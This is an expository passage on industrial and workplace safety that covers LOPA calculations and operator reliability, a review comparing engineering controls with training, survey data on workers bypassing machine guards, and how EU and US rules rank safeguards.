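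A plant could use drills to estimate how often its own operators fail. If they got 29 drills in a row right, the plant could be 95% confident that they fail less than 1 time in 10. Showing with the same confidence that they fail less than 1 time in 100 would take about 300 drills without an error. If 30 operators each did one drill a year, 29 drills would take about a year and 300 would take ten. But operators may expect a drill, so the results might not hold for a real alarm at four in the morning.

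Bridges and colleagues say that most companies have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms, although the method's rules allow no credit for an operator's response without one. An engineer who copies a failure probability of 0.1 from a handbook for an untested operator is guessing. Bridges and colleagues also see handbook figures copied for devices, so that a relief valve in clean gas gets the same figure as one in acid.

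### What testing does for the trip's figure

The trip's probability of failure on demand depends on how often staff test it, because a hidden failure lasts until a test or an overfill reveals it. If hidden failures occur at a rate of λ per year and staff test the trip every T years, a failure goes undiscovered for half the interval on average, so the probability is about λ × T ÷ 2.

Suppose the tank's trip develops a hidden failure 0.04 times a year, or once in 25 years. If it is tested every year, its probability of failure on demand is 0.04 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.02, which is just good enough if the operator is also credited. Without credit for the operator, the trip would need a test about every five weeks to reach 0.002. If the plant tested it only every five years, the probability would rise to about 0.1, the same as the operator's.

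Multiplying the demand rate by the probability of failure suits a trip that rarely has to act. Bridges and colleagues describe a safeguard that is tested once a year, faces ten demands a year and has a failure probability of 0.01. Multiplying gives one accident every ten years. But an accident can happen only after the safeguard has failed, and its failure rate is 0.02 a year, so the true figure is about one accident every fifty years. For a safeguard in constant use, the failure rate matters more than the number of demands.

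Testing does not help when somebody has switched a trip off. Bridges and colleagues complain that the standards' calculation of a safety integrity level covers only the instruments and omits the chance that staff leave the trip in bypass after maintenance or miscalibrate several sensors in the same way. They think a function rated level 3 on paper may perform at level 1 once installed.

Their best evidence for this concerns relief valves, which open mechanically when the pressure gets too high. Several companies found that the valves failed between 0.001 and 0.02 of the time. But many relief valves have manual block valves beside them, and the companies found these closed by mistake between 0.01 and 0.04 of the time, even with seals and tags. A 2015 CCPS book on protection layers therefore gave such a relief valve a failure probability of 0.1, the same as for an operator answering an alarm.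 A plant could use a lower figure if it proved a lower error rate or fitted something more reliable than a tag, such as an interlock that prevents start-up while a block valve is closed.

### How far to trust the result

Bridges and colleagues say the figures in these calculations are usually uncertain by a factor of 10 in either direction. The errors may not cancel when the engineer multiplies the figures, because one management team looks after all the safeguards and can neglect them all at once. Bridges and colleagues consider any calculated frequency below once in 10,000 years meaningless. The tank's target of 2 spills per million years is 50 times lower than that.

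Bridges and colleagues support the limit with the record of nuclear power. Analysts calculated that a reactor would melt down about once in a million years. Bridges and colleagues count eight meltdowns in about 9,000 years of reactor operation, three of them in countries that, they say, do not allow open reporting. The five published cases alone give a rate several hundred times higher than the calculated one. The comparison is rough, because the calculations were made for licences in the United States and elsewhere, while the accidents happened at reactors of every design, including Chernobyl. It is still a reason to doubt very small numbers that nobody has been able to check against experience.

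Bridges and colleagues recommend using LOPA to compare options, not to predict accident rates. A comparison of two trips for the same tank is more trustworthy than either result alone, because an error in the wall's figure affects both equally. Comparing results with and without the operator is less trustworthy, because they differ by a factor of ten only if the engineer's assumed 0.1 probability of operator failure is right. If operators miss half their alarms, a level 1 trip that just meets the 0.02 requirement would allow 10 spills per million years instead of 2.

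### What people do outside the calculation

The layers in the calculation act only after something has gone wrong. Operators also stop things from going wrong, for instance by noticing on their rounds that a level looks odd and correcting it before any alarm sounds. Bridges and colleagues report that site staff may not count a failure that somebody found and corrected in time. If the tank's operators catch half of the control's failures and nobody records them, the real rate is 0.2 a year, not the recorded 0.1. A company that removed the operators would then need a trip that fails no more than 0.001 of the time, which is at the strictest end of level 2.

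Operators' mistakes also create demands on the safeguards. Bridges and Clark put the error rate for a well-managed manual task at about 0.01. If operators set the valves by hand for 50 deliveries a year, they could make a mistake about every two years, five times as often as the level control fails. Where such a mistake could overfill the tank, automating the valves would reduce the risk more than improving the alarm response, and analysts would normally give no credit for the same crew's response to the alarm.

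Operators can also diagnose false alarms and prevent needless shutdowns, which is why *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) calls them a potentially great safeguard. A trip acts on whatever its sensor reports. Bridges and colleagues point out that unnecessary shutdowns raise the risk of an accident when the plant restarts, but LOPA gives the operator no extra credit for preventing these shutdowns.

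The method also covers only accidents that somebody has thought of. Bridges and colleagues think few analysts would have expected an overfilled petrol tank to cause explosions as large as those at the Buncefield depot in England in 2005. Nobody designs a layer for an unforeseen accident, so the people on site have to work out what to do. IEC 61511 makes some provision for this. Unless the plant's safety specification directs otherwise, the designer of an automatic trip must also provide a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that works without the trip's logic.

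## Whether engineered safeguards work better in practice

The failure probabilities in process safety come from handbooks, maintenance records and drills. Injury records allow a different test, in which researchers compare the change in injuries after a workplace fits a device with the change after training or inspections. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed studies of this kind from all industries. It concluded that engineering controls reduce injuries more than other approaches, especially when no worker has to decide to use them, and that this agrees with the hierarchy of controls, though its detailed results only partly support this conclusion.

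### How the review worked

Dyreborg and colleagues ended their search in July 2015. From about 43,000 references they kept 100 studies, which tested 120 interventions. Sixteen were randomised trials, in which the groups that receive the intervention are chosen at random. Thirty were controlled before-and-after studies, which compare a changed workplace with an unchanged one but don't assign them at random. The other 54 used serial measures, with at least three counts over time, and 24 of those had no comparison group. The studies cover nearly 32 million workers, but two evaluations of national programmes account for all but about 300,000 of them.

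The reviewers sorted the interventions by whom they target. Some target individuals, using campaigns and lectures to change attitudes, training and coaching to change behaviour, or exercise to improve fitness. Others target a group or organisation. These include efforts to improve the safety climate (the staff's shared sense of how much safety matters compared with output) and "structural" measures such as laws, inspections, financial incentives, administrative controls and engineering controls. Another 36 interventions combined several types.

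This scheme cannot be used to test every step of the hierarchy. Dyreborg and colleagues count elimination and substitution as engineering, so their averages do not show whether removing a hazard works better than guarding against it. They put training in a separate category and found only two studies of other administrative controls, which they judged insufficient evidence. One covered small liquor stores that improved their lighting, signs and cash handling, which is partly a physical change. The other covered nurses' precautions against infected blood. The reviewers could therefore compare devices with lectures, coaching and campaigns, but not with permits, sign-offs and second checks.

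### Effects on injuries

Most of the results are odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1 means the intervention made no difference, and 0.5 means it halved the odds of injury, which for rare injuries is nearly the same as halving the risk. The range in brackets is the 95% confidence interval. If it includes 1, the result is consistent with the intervention having no effect.

| Type of intervention | Odds ratio for injury | Evidence behind the figure |
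|---|---|---|
| Engineering controls, up to one year | 0.28 (0.10–0.75) | Two controlled studies, pooled |
| Lectures and teaching, up to one year | 0.90 (0.56–1.46) | Three controlled studies, pooled |
| Skills training, one to three years | 0.60 (0.43–0.83) | One controlled study of Swedish drivers |
| Safety climate, changed through supervisors | 0.25 (0.11–0.58) | One trial, minor injuries only |
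| Enforcement of safety law, one to three years | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) | Controlled studies, pooled |
| Combined programmes for individuals and organisations, up to one year | 0.62 (0.40–0.96) | Controlled studies, pooled |

Randomised trials gave weaker results for two of these types. The odds ratio was 0.99 (0.90–1.09) for inspections in Ontario and 0.88 (0.67–1.17) for a combined programme to prevent crime against businesses. The review gives two figures for enforcement over more than three years, 0.77 in the text and 0.96 in a summary table. All the controlled studies of combined programmes for individuals and organisations included at least one engineering control, so they cannot show what the other parts would achieve alone.

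The engineering figure of 0.28 supports the hierarchy best, but it depends on two small pieces of evidence. Banco and colleagues gave young, inexperienced workers a safer case cutter, a knife for opening boxes, and found an odds ratio of 0.51 (0.19–1.37). Grimmond and colleagues studied a redesigned container for used needles and blades and found a ratio of 0.18 (0.11–0.29) for injuries involving the container. The review pooled these two results to get 0.28. But for all injuries from needles and blades, Grimmond and colleagues found a weaker effect, 0.85 (0.74–0.99). Pooling that figure with the case cutter result would give about 0.84.

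The container figure of 0.18 measures how well the device prevents container injuries, the only kind it can prevent, and 0.85 measures how much safer the staff became. Both are useful, but the choice between them matters when comparing devices with training. The three studies of lectures, two of which counted needlestick injuries generally, had a pooled result of 0.90, which is close to the container's 0.85 but much less certain. Dyreborg and colleagues point out that engineering controls usually deal with one specific hazard, whereas many behavioural programmes try to prevent every injury at a workplace. A researcher who judges each by its own target will therefore tend to find a larger effect for the device.

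A fairer comparison tests a device and a human measure against the same injuries. Banco and colleagues also trained workers to use an ordinary case cutter safely, and found a ratio of 0.91 (0.39–2.12), a weaker result than for the new cutter. In a randomised trial on hospital wards, van der Molen and colleagues found a ratio of 0.72 (0.29–1.83) for safer injection needles and a better one, 0.45 (0.15–1.31), for a one-hour interactive session about needlestick injuries. All four intervals include 1, so neither study settles which kind of measure works better.

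The clearest contrast comes from logging in West Virginia. Bell studied companies that began using feller-bunchers, machines that cut trees and replace some of the most hazardous chainsaw work. Compared with the rest of the industry, their odds ratio for injury was 0.27 (0.14–0.52). In the same state, Bell and Grushecky studied a safety programme that gave company representatives eight hours of training, followed by site visits and incentives. Its odds ratio was 1.00 (0.44–2.27). The studies covered different companies, and a firm that can afford a feller-buncher may differ from its competitors in other ways. Still, the difference is large. It is better evidence for the top of the hierarchy than for the middle, because the machine replaced dangerous work instead of protecting the people doing it.

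### Protective clothing among the engineering controls

Two strong results in the engineering group came from things people wear. When surgeons wore two pairs of gloves, the odds of a perforation through the whole barrier were 0.33 (0.21–0.51) times those with one pair. After New York's firefighters received a new protective uniform, their odds of leg burns fell to 0.36 (0.34–0.39) times the earlier level. NIOSH puts gloves and protective clothing on the lowest level of the hierarchy, but Dyreborg and colleagues classed both as engineering because they place a barrier between the person and the hazard.

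Under NIOSH's classification, these results would move from the third level to the fifth, which would narrow the gap between the two levels. The firefighters' result probably overstates the new uniform's benefit. Their head burns fell by 40% over the same period, although the uniform could not have protected their heads, so the fires may have become less dangerous. The surgical study counted holes in gloves, not infections.

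### Devices that nobody has to choose

A safer device protects only the people who use it. In two studies of needles with built-in protection, managers trained the staff and then took the old needles away. Needlestick injuries fell by 80% in one study and 51% in the other. Reddy and Emery found that injuries fell by 22% at a Texas hospital that introduced safer syringes but left the old ones available.

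Schoenfisch and colleagues studied mobile patient lifts introduced with a policy of lifting as little as possible by hand. Injuries fell in a community hospital but not in a medical centre. Staff seldom used the lifts, and each clinical unit had begun to pay for its own work injuries, which gave it a reason to report fewer. The reviewers suspected that this incentive explained the fall better than the lifts did.

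From cases like these, Dyreborg and colleagues concluded that engineering works best when it does not depend on a worker's "decision-to-use". They call devices that work without such a decision passive, and devices that a worker has to operate active. Process engineers use these words differently and class an automatic shutdown as active. In the controlled studies, passive devices in the reviewers' sense had a pooled odds ratio of 0.31 (0.24–0.42).

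The studies with serial measures do not confirm the difference. They gave 0.58 (0.46–0.71) for passive devices and 0.55 (0.30–1.01) for active ones. The two estimates are nearly equal, with a wider interval for active devices, but Dyreborg and colleagues read them as a sign that passive devices work better. The reviewers give no pooled figure from controlled studies of active devices to compare with the 0.31 for passive ones. The idea that passive devices work better is plausible and fits the needle studies well, but those studies compared different hospitals, with different injury rates and staff.

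Studies of safety laws show a similar contrast. After the United States required employers to provide safer needles, injuries fell (odds ratio 0.68, 0.66–0.70). After it required lockout/tagout for machine repairs, Bulzacchelli and colleagues found no reduction in deaths (odds ratio 1.05, 0.87–1.27). They suggested that few firms had complied. Lockout also depends on workers fitting the locks.

### Human measures that worked

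The lowest odds ratio in the table, 0.25 for minor injuries, comes from Zohar's trial in an industrial plant. Zohar trained supervisors to pay more attention to how their teams worked and compared them with other supervisors in the same plant. Each group had 18 supervisors and about 190 workers. Workers' behaviour and their ratings of the safety climate also improved. But the trial did not measure serious injuries, and other studies of safety climate found little or no effect. Kines and colleagues, for example, gave construction foremen feedback every two weeks on how they talked about safety with their crews, and the comparison group did slightly better.

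Gregersen and colleagues tested four approaches among drivers at a Swedish telephone company and followed them for two years. Training of nearly eight hours, much of it in real traffic, gave an odds ratio of 0.60. Three one-hour discussions in small groups gave 0.53 (0.36–0.77), and a bonus that shrank after each accident gave 0.72 (0.53–0.96). The estimate for a campaign with films and pamphlets was in the harmful direction, at 1.39 (0.96–2.01). The company had promised to act on the drivers' suggestions in the discussion groups, so management may deserve some of the credit for that result. The bonus gave drivers a reason to hide accidents from one another and from the company.

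Injuries fell even more at a metalworking site in Norway, where managers made eye protection compulsory and dismissed workers who still refused to wear it after two warnings. Reported eye injuries fell 93%, from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, and stayed low for ten years, even though protective equipment and discipline belong to the bottom two levels of the hierarchy. Without a comparison group, it is hard to say how much the rule achieved, and workers who hurt an eye while breaking the rule had good reason not to report it.

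These results suggest that human safeguards can work well if an organisation puts sustained effort into them, but not that a typical training session will. Dyreborg and colleagues mostly found little or no effect from lectures, coaching and fitness programmes. They say training still has an essential role but is not effective without other measures.

### How much weight the review can bear

Dyreborg and colleagues had too few studies of each type to test for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish successes and leave failures unreported. A hospital may never report that its expensive needles brought no improvement, and a company may never report that its training course failed. Nobody can tell from the review whether publication bias inflates the figures for devices more than those for training.

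Of the 120 interventions, 38 were rated as high-quality evidence, 32 as moderate and 50 as low. Several workplaces had introduced a change because their injury rates were unusually high, and such rates often fall on their own. In one paper mill, the rebuilt production line had started with about six times as many accidents as the comparison department, so much of its apparent improvement (odds ratio 0.44, 0.26–0.74) may be due to chance. Long-term evidence was also weaker, with the serial measures giving only limited evidence of a small effect for engineering controls followed for more than three years.

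The mix of injuries also limits what the evidence can show. Of the 120 interventions, 20 targeted needlesticks and 20 targeted strains from lifting, and only four studies looked at deaths. The reviewers found no study of engineering controls in construction. Most of their engineering evidence therefore concerns frequent, minor harm in hospitals. It offers little help to an engineer choosing between an operator and an automatic trip to prevent a rare tank overflow. Raheemy and colleagues found in a 2026 review that the ranking had more consensus than evidence behind it, and they give no reason to think that the gap has since closed.

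### Forty-two controls in four hospitals

Liberati and colleagues asked whether the ranking suits hospitals. Between 2014 and 2016, clinical teams at four hospitals in England and Scotland looked for hazards in their own work before anything had gone wrong, then planned controls for them. One team worked on the prompt recognition and treatment of sepsis, another on that of blood clots in the veins, and the others on medication safety. Of the 42 controls they planned, 35 were administrative, six were engineering controls and one was a substitution.

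The administrative group included a trolley that kept equipment for treating sepsis in one place, more hours for ward pharmacists, structured handovers between shifts, training, and a noticeboard naming the month's best performer. These very different measures all count as weak under the hierarchy. The one substitution replaced several kinds of pump for preventing blood clots with a single standard model. The pumps are themselves a safeguard, so the team had replaced a confusing safeguard with a clearer one, and the hazard of blood clots remained.

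Liberati and colleagues did not measure whether any of the 42 controls reduced harm. Their count shows what hospital teams tend to propose. They acknowledge that this could be because hospitals are poor at devising controls, but they favour the explanation that the hierarchy fits clinical work badly, and give three reasons.

Their most general criticism, made about training, is that a single label covers good and bad versions of a measure. The studies in the Dyreborg review support this for devices too. Safer needles cut injuries by 80% at one site, while patient lifts made no difference at another, and both were engineering controls.

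Liberati and colleagues also object that the hierarchy ignores how well a control fits its hazard. If staff make errors because they do not know a procedure, teaching it to them may do more than any new equipment. Dyreborg and colleagues found some support for this, since interventions worked better when their designers had good evidence about what caused the injuries. One hospital programme against slips and falls began by investigating the causes, then changed floors, removed ice, improved housekeeping and gave slip-resistant shoes to the staff most at risk. The programme, which combined measures from several levels of the hierarchy, had an odds ratio of 0.42 (0.33–0.54).

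The remaining objection is that the ranking leaves out the organisation around a control. A measure may need support from managers, backing from respected clinicians and time to become routine. Devices can need this support too, as a programme that introduced lifting equipment and training shows. Back injuries fell while Martin and colleagues were putting the programme in place, but fell less afterwards. The team had less money, nowhere convenient to store the lifts and nobody in charge of them.

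A defender of the hierarchy can reply that it is meant to prompt teams to consider removing a hazard before they settle for a poster, not to predict that every device will work better than every training course. Liberati and colleagues accept that it may be useful as a prompt. They cite work by Card and colleagues, who turned the hierarchy's strategies into brainstorming prompts and found that people then came up with more options and more varied ones.

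That reply answers the objections but weakens the doctrine. NIOSH says it orders the controls by general effectiveness, which is a prediction about averages. The Dyreborg review gives that prediction moderate support, at least when engineered controls are compared with lectures and coaching. Anyone who uses the ranking to score a particular plan, as hospital investigators do, needs to know whether a specific device will do better than a specific course for a given hazard, and they can't learn that from an average or a prompt.

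### When workers defeat the guards

Comparing devices with people assumes that the devices stay in use. German accident insurers had noticed that workers often bridged or removed the guards on machines, and they commissioned a study of metalworking firms in 2004 and 2005. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) examined how common this was and why people did it. The survey drew 940 completed questionnaires, and the insurers' technical staff used a longer questionnaire to examine particular cases they found in the field. According to KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), workers had defeated around 37% of protective devices, temporarily or permanently. Many of the machines were fairly new.

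*Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, published by the insurers' national association, DGUV, reports a later online survey by the insurers' research institute of safety staff in all industries. The 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals, estimated on average that people had defeated guards on 27.2% of the machines in their care. They estimated that this was only for a particular task on 17.2% of machines and permanent on 10%. A permanently defeated guard is more dangerous because colleagues may not know about it.

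The fall from 37% to 27.2% is not evidence of progress, because the older figure is a share of devices in metalworking firms and the newer one is a share of machines in all industries. The newer figure also averages the widely varying impressions of people who chose to answer a survey that DGUV advertised at trade fairs and on social media. However, 57.3% of respondents thought that workers defeated guards less often than ten years earlier, while 18.5% thought they did so more often.

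Even a rough figure of 10% affects process engineers' calculations. If each machine in a factory has one interlocked guard, and somebody has permanently disabled the guard on one machine in ten, then on average the guards will fail at least 1 time in 10 when workers need them, however reliable their switches. Engineers customarily assume the same failure probability for a trained operator answering an alarm. The guards' true failure rate would be higher, because workers also defeat guards temporarily for jobs that put their hands near moving parts.

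When DGUV asked which jobs lead people to do this, respondents most often named finding and clearing faults (63.3%), setting up the machine (52.1%) and repairs (51.1%). In each of these jobs, a worker may need to watch the machine move at close range, and many machines offer no safe way to do so. In *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, Hofmann (2022) attributes most cases to shortcomings in the machine's protective design. If a guard makes a job slower or impossible, workers see the guard as harassment.

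The type of guard matters as well. Of the respondents, 45.4% said that people often or constantly defeated movable guards, such as a door with an interlock, compared with 32.1% for fixed guards and 14.9% for devices such as light curtains, which stop the machine without putting anything in the worker's way. All of these are engineering controls, and NIOSH already advises designers to choose ones that do not make the work harder.

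Of the respondents, 50.8% recalled a case in which a supervisor knew that a guard had been defeated, and only 17% could rule it out. A quarter (25.7%) said that a defeated guard had led to an accident at a workplace they looked after, and another 27.1% reported a near miss. About a fifth (21.3%) said that a manufacturer's staff had at some point defeated a guard there, mainly while installing or testing a machine. Some machines arrived with a spare actuator, a part that can make the interlock register an open door as closed.

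EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks across Europe, cites an estimate that defeated guards cause about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany. The survey behind it is a doubtful source, because it asked whether a firm had ever had such an accident, not how many people had been hurt.

Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, reports a statistically significant link between supervisors' tolerance of tampering and both the frequency of defeated guards and the accidents that follow. Tolerance may not be the cause, since a badly designed machine could lead workers to defeat its guard and supervisors to look away. When asked what would help most, 72.4% of respondents chose smarter guards, such as controls that detect tampering, and 66.9% chose a clear commitment by management. Otto advises that supervisors are the best protection against tampering until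 every workplace has guards that are easy to use and hard to defeat.

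## How law and standards turn the preference into a duty

An employer cannot always choose training over a device, even if they expect training to work better. Laws and standards in many countries require firms to prefer some safeguards over others, but they rank different things. Most are weaker than the five-level hierarchy that trainers teach, and many excuse a firm when the preferred control is not feasible.

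### The European principles

The European Union's *Council Directive of 12 June 1989* (1989), usually called the Framework Directive, sets employers' basic safety duties in almost every kind of work. Article 6(2) lists nine "general principles of prevention" that employers must follow. In shortened form, they are:

- (a) avoid risks
- (b) evaluate the risks that cannot be avoided
- (c) combat risks at source
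- (d) adapt the work to the individual
- (e) adapt to technical progress
- (f) replace the dangerous with the non-dangerous or less dangerous
- (g) develop a coherent policy covering technology, the organisation of work and working conditions
- (h) give collective protective measures priority over individual ones
- (i) give workers appropriate instructions

EU directives bind governments, which must write the duties into national law. Northern Ireland did so by copying the list into a schedule to its regulations, titled *General Principles of Prevention*.

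The Directive's list is probably not a ranking, although it resembles the hierarchy of controls in starting with avoidance and ending with instructions. Evaluating a risk does not control it, and substitution comes three places below combating risks at source, which would be odd in a ranking. Only principle (h) contains the word "priority". It puts a hood above a respirator, but not a fan interlock above an apprentice who checks the fan, because the interlock and the apprentice protect the same people. OSHwiki, an encyclopedia on workplace safety, describes the Directive as giving priority to eliminating risks at source, which is a fair account of the Directive's spirit but goes further than its wording.

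Other parts of the Directive apply more directly to human safeguards. Principle (d) includes alleviating monotonous work, so an employer who pays someone to watch a dial for eight hours creates the kind of job it is meant to improve. Article 13 forbids workers to disconnect or remove safety devices arbitrarily, but under Article 5(3) their duties do not reduce the employer's responsibility. A German firm whose staff have bypassed a machine guard therefore cannot answer an inspector simply by blaming them. Article 6(5) bars employers from making workers pay for safety measures, which fits the reading of the hierarchy as a rule about who should carry the burden.

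### What the American rules rank

Under the US rule on air contaminants, 29 CFR 1910.1000(e), if workers breathe more of a substance than the limit allows, "administrative or engineering controls must first be determined and implemented whenever feasible." Protective equipment is for cases where those controls cannot achieve full compliance.

The "or" means that the rule ranks engineering and administrative controls above respirators but does not rank one above the other. If the vapour in the print shop exceeded a legal limit, the owner could fit a hood or rotate the staff so that nobody breathed too much in one shift. The noise rule, 1910.95(b)(1), also calls for "feasible administrative or engineering controls" and requires hearing protection where these don't reduce the noise enough.

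The respirator rule, 1910.134(a), which OSHA copied from the 1969 respirator standard, is stricter. It requires engineering controls "as far as feasible", such as enclosure, ventilation and less toxic materials, and doesn't mention rotation or supervision as an alternative.

OSHA's guidance, *Hazard Prevention and Control*, calls controlling a hazard at its source the "first and best strategy". But inspectors cite employers for breaking rules, and the air and noise rules do not contain that preference. OSHA has gone further for some hazards. Its asbestos rule forbids employers to meet the exposure limit by rotating workers, which would spread the exposure over more people. Its rule on infected blood groups engineering controls with safer ways of working. But according to the University System of Georgia's *Engineering and Work Practice Controls*, a training page on that rule, employers must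 ignore protective equipment when deciding which jobs expose staff, so a hospital cannot classify a nurse as unexposed because she wears gloves.

### The two standards that rank in order

ISO 45001, the international standard for managing workplace safety, sets out the five-level hierarchy in clause 8.1.2. Its third level is wider than NIOSH's because it combines engineering controls with "reorganization of work". A warehouse that moves its deliveries to hours when nobody is on foot in the loading bay could count this as a third-level control, although NIOSH would call it administrative. The standard binds only firms that adopt it, often to win a certificate or a contract. It requires them to have a process that applies the hierarchy, so an auditor can question how a firm chose a control but cannot require a particular one.

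The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which replaces an older directive in January 2027, leaves manufacturers less room. It makes the three-step method law by requiring them to apply its principles "in the order given", first designing the machine to be inherently safe, then protecting against the risks that remain, and then informing users of any that are left. Manufacturers must also make guards hard to bypass, so the duty covers the bypassing that the German insurers measured.

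| Text | Comes first | Comes last | Place of rules and supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Directive, Article 6(2) | Avoiding risks, though the order is not stated to be binding | Instructions to workers | Part of an overall policy |
| Air contaminants and noise rules | Engineering or administrative controls | Protective equipment | Level with engineering |
| Respirator rule | Engineering, including substitution | Respirators | Not mentioned |
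| ISO 45001, clause 8.1.2 | Elimination | Protective equipment | Fourth of five, but reorganised work is third |
| Machinery Regulation | Inherently safe design | Information for users | Left to the buyer |

### How "feasible" limits the duty

Under American rules, how far an employer must go before relying on protective equipment depends on what is "feasible". According to *"Feasible" Controls*, a summary by the training company OSHAcademy, a control is technically feasible if the know-how exists or could be adapted, and the control has a reasonable chance of reducing exposure. Economic feasibility is harder to define. J. J. Keller (2024) reports that OSHA generally prefers engineering controls if work can continue and the cost is not "financially crippling", but adds that the meaning is open to debate in some cases.

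The longest argument has been about noise. OSHA's limit is 90 decibels over an eight-hour day, and each extra 5 decibels halves the time allowed. In OSHRC's *John Hassal Inc*, a metal fastener maker's machines produced 95 to 102 decibels at the operators' stations for about seven hours a day, though the limit is four hours at 95 decibels and about an hour and a half at 102. Some employees had only cotton or Swedish wool in their ears. OSHA cited the firm for failing to use feasible engineering controls and proposed a penalty of $35.

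The Commission had decided in another case in 1976 that feasibility under the noise rule meant weighing costs against benefits. Five years later, in a case about cotton dust, the US Supreme Court read "feasible" in the Occupational Safety and Health Act as "capable of being done", and held that Congress had already placed workers' health above the cost of protecting it. The ruling concerned new standards for toxic substances, so people could still argue about whether it applied to noise.

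In 1983 OSHA settled the matter in favour of employers by telling its inspectors to cite a firm for missing noise controls only if the controls were feasible and either the noise was so loud, at around 100 decibels, that earplugs or earmuffs might not protect workers reliably, or the controls cost less than an effective programme of hearing tests, training and protectors. By OSHA's formula, the eight-hour average noise in the Hassal case was about 94 decibels at the quietest stations and about 101 at the loudest. Under the 1983 policy, the loudest stations could still lead to a citation, but the quietest probably would not if the firm ran an effective hearing programme that cost less than quieter machines.

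Suppose a similar factory could enclose eight machines for $20,000 each and use the enclosures for ten years. The enclosures would cost $16,000 a year, while a hearing programme for 30 workers at $350 each would cost $10,500 a year. Because the programme is cheaper, the policy would let the factory rely on earplugs indefinitely at 94 decibels, even though the rule ranks them last.

OSHA tried to change this in October 2010. It proposed to read "feasible" in the noise rule as "capable of being done", so that a control would be economically feasible unless its cost threatened the employer's ability to stay in business. The factory above would almost certainly have had to build the enclosures. Business groups objected to the expense, and OSHA withdrew the proposal in January 2011, saying the problem needed more public outreach and more resources than it had expected. The 1983 policy stayed in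 place, so earplugs rank differently in the rule's wording than in its enforcement. An employer who read only the rule would overestimate the duty.

A recent case addressed the related question of whether a regulator must assume that people use their protective equipment. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had banned 40 uses of the solvent methylene chloride and restricted 13 others. According to the National Law Review's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA*, the federal Fifth Circuit appeals court struck down the rule in September 2026 because it found that EPA had exceeded its authority and lacked sufficient evidence. Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026) reports that the court also rejected EPA's assumption that workers go without protective equipment where the record shows otherwise.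 The ruling binds only courts in the Fifth Circuit, but EPA has since sent a rule with a similar approach for final review. A regulator that assumes workers wear respirators will find less remaining risk, and so less reason to ban a solvent. Process engineers face the same choice when they decide whether to count on an operator to answer an alarm.

### Rules that demand a written comparison

If the law only requires a firm to prefer better controls, the firm can comply while barely looking for them. California closed this loophole for its oil refineries after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in August 2012. A corroded pipe ruptured, and a vapour cloud engulfed 19 workers, who escaped. About 15,000 people nearby sought medical treatment. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, found that Chevron staff had recommended closer inspection or more corrosion-resistant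 steel in the years before the fire.

California's rule, adopted in 2017, requires a "hierarchy of hazard control analysis". A team must document the possible safeguards for each hazard and recommend them in a fixed order:

1. First-order inherent safety, which eliminates the hazard.
2. Second-order inherent safety, which makes a release less severe or less likely without add-on devices.
3. Passive safeguards.
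4. Active safeguards.
5. Procedural safeguards.

Replacing the Richmond pipe with corrosion-resistant steel would be a second-order measure, because it makes a leak less likely without adding a device. The team must also consider what other refineries have achieved in practice. An employer who rejects a recommendation as infeasible must justify the decision in writing and cannot rely on cost alone. This is stricter than the noise policy, under which an employer can choose a hearing programme over building a quieter machine because the programme is cheaper.

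EPA adopted a national requirement in March 2024 for plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. Its definitions of inherent, passive, active and procedural measures match the four groups that Hendershot illustrated with lawnmowers. Petroleum and chemical plants in its strictest programme must evaluate safer technologies in their regular hazard reviews. They must also assess whether inherently safer designs are practicable if they are within a mile of another such plant, are refineries that use hydrogen fluoride for alkylation, or have had a reportable accident since their last review. EPA counted 662 facilities that must make this further assessment.

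Those plants must also act on the result by implementing at least one passive measure, an inherently safer design, or a combination of active and procedural measures that reduces the risk at least as much as a passive one would. Training alone therefore cannot satisfy the rule. However, a plant may choose a passive measure, such as a wall around the hazard, even if it has found a practicable way to remove the hazard.

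### Where the federal requirement stands

In February 2026 EPA proposed to withdraw most of these duties. Its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) would free existing plants from all three. For new processes in any industry, it would keep only the initial evaluation. EPA had required a similar analysis in 2017 and dropped it in 2019, so this would be the second repeal.

EPA argues partly from cost. It estimates that the duty to implement a measure costs plants $168.7 million a year, while accidents at the affected plants cost an average of $277.6 million a year from 2014 to 2023. The measures would have to prevent about 60% of that damage to pay for themselves, or 75% if the cost of the analyses is included, and EPA knows of no data suggesting that they would. The calculation is sound for the damage it counts, but EPA acknowledges that the accident figure omits some kinds.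 Ten years of records may also include none of the rare, very large releases that inherent safety is best suited to preventing.

EPA also points to a fall in accidents from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The number of registered facilities fell slightly too, so the rate per facility dropped by about 41%. This suggests that existing programmes work, but it cannot show whether the 2024 rule would have helped, because plants have until May 10, 2027 to comply. The affected plants also do not look especially safe, since they are about 6% of registered facilities but had 27% of the accidents that caused harm off site. That gap is partly because a past accident is one way for a plant to enter the group.

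There is little evidence on whether such rules work. New Jersey has had comparable requirements for years, and in 2019 EPA justified the first repeal on the grounds that the state's accident rates were no lower than national rates. EPA later decided that New Jersey had too few accidents in the relevant industries, between zero and two a year, to support any conclusion.

EPA also questions the hierarchy itself. It argues that layers of ordinary safeguards may protect people as well as some inherently safer technologies, or better, and that changing a process can introduce new hazards, as the replacements for naphtha did. It adds that owners are in the best position to judge. For hydrogen fluoride, which it describes as lethal at 30 parts per million, it cites estimates that modifying or replacing one alkylation unit would cost $50 million to $900 million. Six of the 43 refineries accounted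 for 89% of the group's accident costs over the decade, so EPA would rather pursue those six through enforcement than regulate all 43. But enforcement after an accident comes too late for the people already hurt, and refineries that have had no accidents still hold the acid.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Administration Weakens Safeguards* (2026) condemns the proposal as a danger to workers, first responders and people who live near chemical plants. The law firm Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) notes that industry, state governments or environmental groups have sued over each version of the rule, and expects more lawsuits. The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda lists the change at the proposed-rule stage. Until EPA makes it final, the 2024 requirements remain law.

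### Design before warning

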